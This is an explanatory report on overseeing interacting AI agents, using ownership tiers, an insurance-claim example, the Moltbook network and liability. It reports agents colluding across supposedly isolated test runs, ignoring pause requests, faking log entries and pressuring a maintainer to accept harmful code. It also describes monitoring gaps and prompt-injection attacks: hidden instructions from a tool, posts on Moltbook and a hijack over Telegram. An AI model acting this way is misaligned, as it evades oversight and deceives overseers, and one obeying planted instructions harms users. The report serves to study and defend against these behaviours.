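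The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported contact between runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, instances of the model coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Mythos 5 also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code during the same tests. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than OpenAI's case, but it shows that the behaviour is not limited to one company's models. In all three cases, agents that were meant to work separately found a place to write where agents in other runs could read.

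### Was it a swarm?

Some of the agents called themselves a "swarm", and both OpenAI and journalists have used the word. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) goes further and describes an organisation with a "sprawling hierarchy" and a "new boss". One can object that these terms suggest a single entity with a common will, while the evidence shows a much looser group.

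The agents often interfered with one another. They overwrote shared files and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Of the non-file messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and only about 5% dealt with coordination. Many agents may have pursued the same goal simply because they had the same problem. Their use of the word "swarm" is weak evidence of coordination, since they could have picked it up from the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

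"Swarm" can also describe many individuals without a common will whose actions fit together because they respond to one another, and there is good evidence that the agents behaved this way. They took on specialised jobs and waited when a coordinator asked them to. Some risked their own tasks for the group. One agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early for an experiment after others pressed it to, although it believed it was already disqualified and had little to lose.

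The evidence fits this looser meaning better than a hierarchy with a boss. It also suggests that removing one leader would not have stopped the group, because the founder found a successor and new coordinators emerged for the attack. Activity fell after the attack's main coordinators stopped on 12 July. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, so the fall does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

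### Measuring the effective architecture

To notice such a change, an overseer has to record which runs actually receive information from which others. The monitoring software can draw an arrow from one run to another whenever the second reads something the first wrote. If the runs are meant to be isolated, there should be no arrows.

The most useful figure is then the size of the largest connected group. Suppose 53 of 20,000 agents are in contact and each reads messages from the other 52. That makes 53 × 52 = 2,756 arrows, an average of only 0.14 per agent across the population, which is easy to overlook. But the largest group has grown from 1 agent to 53. Once a group exists, the share of assignments that each member sends shows whether it has a coordinator.

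Drawing these arrows requires a list of every place that more than one run can write to, including package stores, caches and public websites. The contents of such places can also reveal misuse. The part of Artifactory that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent. After a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of a software store. A daily count of unusual entries would have shown that something was wrong without anyone reading the messages.

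The records must also show which run took each action and when. Before the July rebuild, many runs shared one login, and afterwards agents could create the message folders without logging in, which made it harder to tell who had written what. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. An overseer also cannot rely only on records that agents can alter. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, mostly as small experiments. Separate logins for each run and a log kept outside the agents' machines would remove much of this uncertainty.

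The list will still miss some channels, so the overseer should also compare what the runs do. Copies of one model behave alike even without contact, so high similarity alone is weak evidence of contact. A sudden rise in similarity among agents with different tasks is stronger evidence. On 11 July, hundreds of agents that had been given many different programs to attack turned to the same company within hours. Every hour, the software could use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the mix of actions across tasks, and raise an alarm if the differences shrink quickly. A common cause such as a faulty update could produce the same pattern, so investigators would have to check whether the agents had read the same material before their behaviour converged.

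None of these measurements helps if staff see the result and let the run continue. Staff did this on 27 June, 22 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate. For the most serious alerts, it expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

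## One owner, several owners or none: which rules can reach the system

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so it could end the whole test once its staff understood what was happening. Because Hugging Face owned none of the agents, it could only shut them out of its own servers.

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, by mutual agreement or as a condition of using a platform. In an open environment, agents interact with no shared authority, although some owners may choose to follow the same standards.

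| Who can... | One owner | Several owners, shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set permissions | The owner | Each firm for its own agents, within the shared rules | Each owner for its own agents |
| Read logs | The owner, all of them | Each firm its own, plus whatever the rules make others share | Each owner its own; outsiders see only public actions |
| Test the whole | The owner | The firms together, in a shared test environment | Nobody; an owner can only simulate the strangers |
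| Stop an agent | The owner | The agent's own firm; a platform can cut off its access | The agent's owner; a website can block it from that site |
| Compensate a victim | The owner | The firm that the agreement makes liable | Whoever the victim can identify, if anyone |

The last row is an inference from who has control, because Reid and colleagues discuss liability clauses in contracts but leave legal doctrine to lawyers.

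The tier does not depend on centralisation. A marketplace with one ranking program can serve hundreds of sellers' agents, and a single company's staff assistants may have no orchestrator. Reid and colleagues also count a division or team as an organisation if it makes its own rules, so two departments of one bank may need a federated agreement.

A system can also change tier without its owner deciding anything. A help desk built for human customers becomes part of an open environment as soon as a customer sends an AI agent to it.

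### One insurance claim in three settings

Suppose a burst pipe causes $12,000 of damage to a kitchen. The insurer runs three agents: one reads the claim form, one assesses the claim and one makes payments. The reading agent mistakenly dates the damage to before the policy began, so the assessing agent rejects a valid claim.

With one owner, this is fairly easy to fix. The insurer can compare the agents' logs, find the wrong date and pay the customer. It can then run all three agents together on old claims with known outcomes to see how often the mistake occurs.

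The insurer can also give only the payment agent access to money, but that isn't enough if the payment agent obeys any request from the other two. The reading agent could then trigger a payment it has no permission to make. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The insurer can prevent it by having the payment software check, at the moment of payment, that the claim has a valid approval.

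Even when one organisation controls the whole system, mistakes may not be corrected quickly. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage runs agents from several developers in one shared environment. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. The mistake spread despite the diversity of models, and four agents searched for the list for four days although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Sage banned o3 after months of similar behaviour.

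Now suppose the insurer asks a builder's agent for a repair quote and another firm's agent for a fraud check. All three firms use a form with a field called "incident date". The insurer takes this to mean the day the pipe burst, but the builder's agent enters the day the builder inspected the damage. Every message fits the form, and each firm's log shows its own agent working correctly.

Shared rules can define the field, require joint tests and set up a common log in which each firm signs its own entries. A signature shows only that the firm stands by the entry, which may still be false. The rules should also specify who pays while the firms argue. For example, the insurer could pay the customer first and then recover the money from the builder. But no agreement can reverse some kinds of harm, such as the builder's staff reading a customer's whole file after the insurer's agent sends it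 to the builder.

In the open version, the customer's own agent files the claim through the insurer's public website. To support the claim, the agent finds a free estimating tool in a public directory and sends the tool photographs and the policy document. The tool returns a $19,000 estimate and a hidden instruction to approve the claim. The tool's publisher may know little about how it works, since coding agents now write many such tools. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol in early 2025 and in 62% a year later.

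The insurer can't inspect the customer's agent or the tool, so it can only limit what its own agents do. For example, it can have them treat all submitted text as evidence, never as instructions, and send large claims to a person. Reid and colleagues contrast this locked-down design with a general-purpose agent that relies on voluntary standards to decide whom to trust. The locked-down agent is safer today but can do much less.

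These precautions protect the insurer better than the customer. If the insurer rejects the claim as fraud, the customer has lost the money and some private data, and the directory may not name the tool's publisher.

### Moltbook, an open network with a central instruction file

Moltbook, a forum where agents post and people may only watch, is an example of an open network. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. It was built around OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and connect to a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) dates OpenClaw's first release to November 2025.

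OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. Moltbook becomes part of that routine when the agent installs a file that directs it to keep downloading further instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them step by step (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*).

Control of the network is therefore split between the agents' owners and Moltbook. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that an owner's settings stay on the owner's machine, where Moltbook cannot read them. But Moltbook can change one file to redirect every agent that downloads its instructions, and so could an attacker who took over the server.

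Moltbook's own figures greatly overstated its size. It claimed 1.5 million agents within days, but security researchers at Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, an average of 88 agents each. According to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report, the researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. By March, Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected posts from 120,811 agents in the 40 days to 9 March, about 4% of the 2.8 million claimed. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026, revised in October) analyses about 185,000 active agents.

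### How much of the activity was autonomous

Some posts attracted worldwide attention because agents seemed to be founding a religion or plotting against people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested whether the agents had acted on their own by measuring how regularly they posted. An agent on a fixed schedule should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the gaps uneven. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

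CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Li classified agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in a two-week period, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours without any human involvement and posts with probability p each time. Over a long record, its CoV averages √(1 − p). If it posts on half of its wake-ups, its CoV is about 0.71, which Li's method classes as unclear. It would have to post on more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. A high CoV is better evidence of a person's involvement, but an owner who switches off the computer every night could also produce one. Some agents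 also had only four gaps to measure.

An outage on Moltbook supports Li's general approach. The site went offline for about 44 hours after a security failure, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, though it doesn't show that those owners wrote the posts. Li separately checked the posts' content and the owners' profiles, and found no clear link between either and timing.

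### What went wrong and which rules worked

The security failure was a database that Moltbook left open to the public. TechRadar reports that it exposed access keys for 1.5 million agents, over 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent, so even a complete record of posts would not have shown who wrote them.

Agents also faced attacks through posts. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents that read the site. Of these, 60 were copies of one post by the same account. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that, in the same assessment, unregulated cryptocurrency activity made up 19.3% of all content. Some agents published their owners' passwords and keys. The other agents did little to moderate this, and only 1,084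 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to see which rules changed the agents' behaviour. Limits that the software enforced, such as a maximum posting rate, worked at once. Advice to stay on topic or upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, and that such activity fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened.

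These comparisons had no control group, so other events may explain part of each change. Even so, the pattern is good evidence that a platform can govern behaviour on its own site by building a rule into the software. It cannot govern what an agent does elsewhere. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used a hidden instruction to make an OpenClaw agent accept an attacker's messages through Telegram, a separate chat service.

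Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht joined Meta's AI laboratory. The agents still belonged to their users.

### Identifiers for agents and their owners

If an agent causes harm in an open environment, the victim needs to know whom to contact. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running instance of an agent its own identifier, linked to an accountable person or organisation.

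Moltbook's sign-up process shows why both parts matter. A person had to verify each agent by email and with a post on X, but one person could verify any number of agents. A limit of five per person would have allowed the 17,000 account holders at most 85,000 agents instead of 1.5 million. Such a limit also makes it harder for one owner to rig votes or reviews using many false identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. But the limit works only if people can't easily create extra accounts.

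Technical standards for digital credentials already exist, but there is no issuer that most people trust. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but it has little reason to issue one to an agent on somebody's home computer. Cancelling a credential is also difficult without a central service that everyone consults. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

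Privacy is a serious objection to giving agents identifiers. If an agent uses the same identifier to buy medicine, book travel and write to a lawyer, anyone who combines the records can follow its owner's life. An agent could prove only what the other side needs to know, for example that it has enough money, without revealing its bank balance. It could also use a different identifier for each service, with a trusted body keeping the link to the owner and revealing it only after a serious complaint. That body would need strict rules because it would hold very sensitive data.

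Identifiers also have limits, because an attacker can refuse to use one or steal somebody else's. The exposed Moltbook keys made such theft possible. A website can turn away agents without identifiers, but an agent that pretends to be a person may still get in.

### Incident reports and spending limits

An attack that reaches many firms may look trivial to each of them. Suppose 30 insurers each notice one strange request from a repair-estimate tool. None has much reason to investigate, but 30 reports about the same tool would reveal a pattern.

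According to Reid and colleagues, existing databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already become public. Firms keep quiet about the failures they catch themselves, partly to protect their reputations, so the most useful cases are the least likely to appear. A shared reporting system would need a common format, a way to report without public blame, and a way to keep customers' details out of the reports. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. Insurers could use the same approach, though reports about agents may need more context than reports about payments.

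A payment system can enforce a spending limit without anyone having to notice a pattern. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, its owner cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a purchase above the new limit. The payment system should check the limit at the moment of payment. A waiting period before the deal becomes final would give the owner another chance to stop it.

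A limit on each agent is weak if one owner can run many. With a cap of $1,000 per agent, an owner with 88 agents can spend $88,000. The cap has to apply to the owner's total, which again requires reliable identifiers. Payment companies are well placed to enforce this, because even an agent with no fixed location usually needs their networks to spend money. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Payment controls do not help with harm that involves no payment, such as leaking a file.

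Limits and delays also have drawbacks. If a person takes five minutes to approve each of 1,000 purchases a day, approval takes 83 hours of work a day, which requires more than ten full-time staff. A firm could reserve approval for the largest 5% and let the rest go through after an hour's delay. Approval would then take about four hours a day, but the firm would have to accept some mistakes in small purchases.

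Voluntary limits are unlikely to last when agents compete. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that limit their use of a shared resource lose out to those that don't. Relying on owners to prevent price collusion is even harder, because they profit from it. In both cases, the platform has to enforce the rule.

### Liability and insurance

Even a complete log may not show who should be held liable. Reid and colleagues distinguish three problems: some records are missing, the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or no single step was decisive. Better logs help with the first two problems, but they can't trace the harm to one agent if ten agents each did something reasonable and the combination caused it.

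An agreement can avoid this problem by assigning responsibility in advance. In the federated version of the kitchen claim, the insurer would be responsible to the customer whatever the cause. This gives the insurer a reason to choose careful partners, but the partners may take less care unless they later bear some of the cost. In an open environment there may be no agreement, and even an owner the victim can identify may have no money.

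Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should address AI risks and who is most exposed to them. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, but judged users and the public the most vulnerable. This mismatch is a reason to make developers pay for part of the losses, since otherwise they can save money on safety while others suffer the harm. But the survey covered AI risks in general, so it doesn't settle how to divide the cost between a developer and a person who gave an agent reckless instructions.

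Insurance could ensure that money is available, but it is difficult to provide when agents are similar. Suppose 10,000 owners each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be within about $2 million of that, so an insurer can plan for it. If all the agents run on one model and a shared flaw would make them all cause losses in the same year, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected total is the same, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

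An insurer would therefore need to know which model each customer uses, and might charge more when too many customers depend on the same one. It would also need a record of past losses to set prices. Too few incident reports are shared, so it is hard to estimate how likely a loss is or how correlated losses are across customers.

### Markets designed for agents

Some proposals would build rules into the markets where agents trade. Reid and colleagues cite *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) on commitment devices, which let an agent make a promise that others can enforce. One form is a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it when a condition is met. A builder's agent could deposit $500 and lose it if a leaking pipe is not fixed by Friday. The program can hold the deposit reliably, but somebody has to report whether the pipe is fixed, and the customer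 and the builder have opposite reasons to lie.

For scarce resources, Reid and colleagues suggest prices, quotas or rationing, citing *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) by Tomašev and colleagues. Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million requests to a busy job queue when requests were free. At one cent each, those requests would have cost $24,000, giving the agents' owners a strong reason to program them to send requests less often.

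A price works less well if some owners can easily afford it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of a loop in which capable agents earn more, buy more computing power and become more capable still. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices, though nobody reinvested the gains. Reid and colleagues suggest taxes or ceilings as possible corrections, but an open environment has no authority that can collect the tax or enforce the ceiling.

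Reputation scores could help agents choose partners without a central authority. But false identities can praise one another, and Reid and colleagues report that language models tend to overweight praise when summarising opinions. A useful score would have to count verified owners instead of accounts and encourage honest complaints.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have started to publish guidance on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its Five Eyes intelligence partners. Reid and colleagues recommend both as a baseline for governing single agents.

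Reid and colleagues also cite Singapore's framework for two measures that matter when different firms' agents interact. One is to label each piece of data with its origin and keep the label as the data passes between agents, so that investigators can trace an attack to its source. The other is to map which data crosses organisational boundaries, so that each firm can check its legal duties. They cite material from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for tests that deliberately break the links between agents. Another standard, AIUC-1, requires logs of the full chain of agents' actions, but on its own a standard binds only the organisations that adopt it.

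Many existing laws rest on general principles, and how these apply to agents' conduct is still unsettled. Reid and colleagues propose no new laws, but their list of controls covers three of the four dimensions: caps on the number of agents, a mixture of models, and restrictions on which channels agents may use. They present these as options for an organisation to consider, not as duties.

A legal duty based on any of these dimensions would need a precise way to measure that dimension. Suppose a law required an outside safety test for any system with more than 1,000 agents. Whether Moltbook needed a test could depend on whether the regulator counted registered accounts, active agents or each owner's agents. A company with 1,500 agents could also divide them between two subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The law would have to count all agents under common control that can affect one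 another, including through unplanned channels. A duty based on topology would also be difficult to measure. OpenAI's tests would have counted as isolated on paper while 1,200 agents were sharing a message board.
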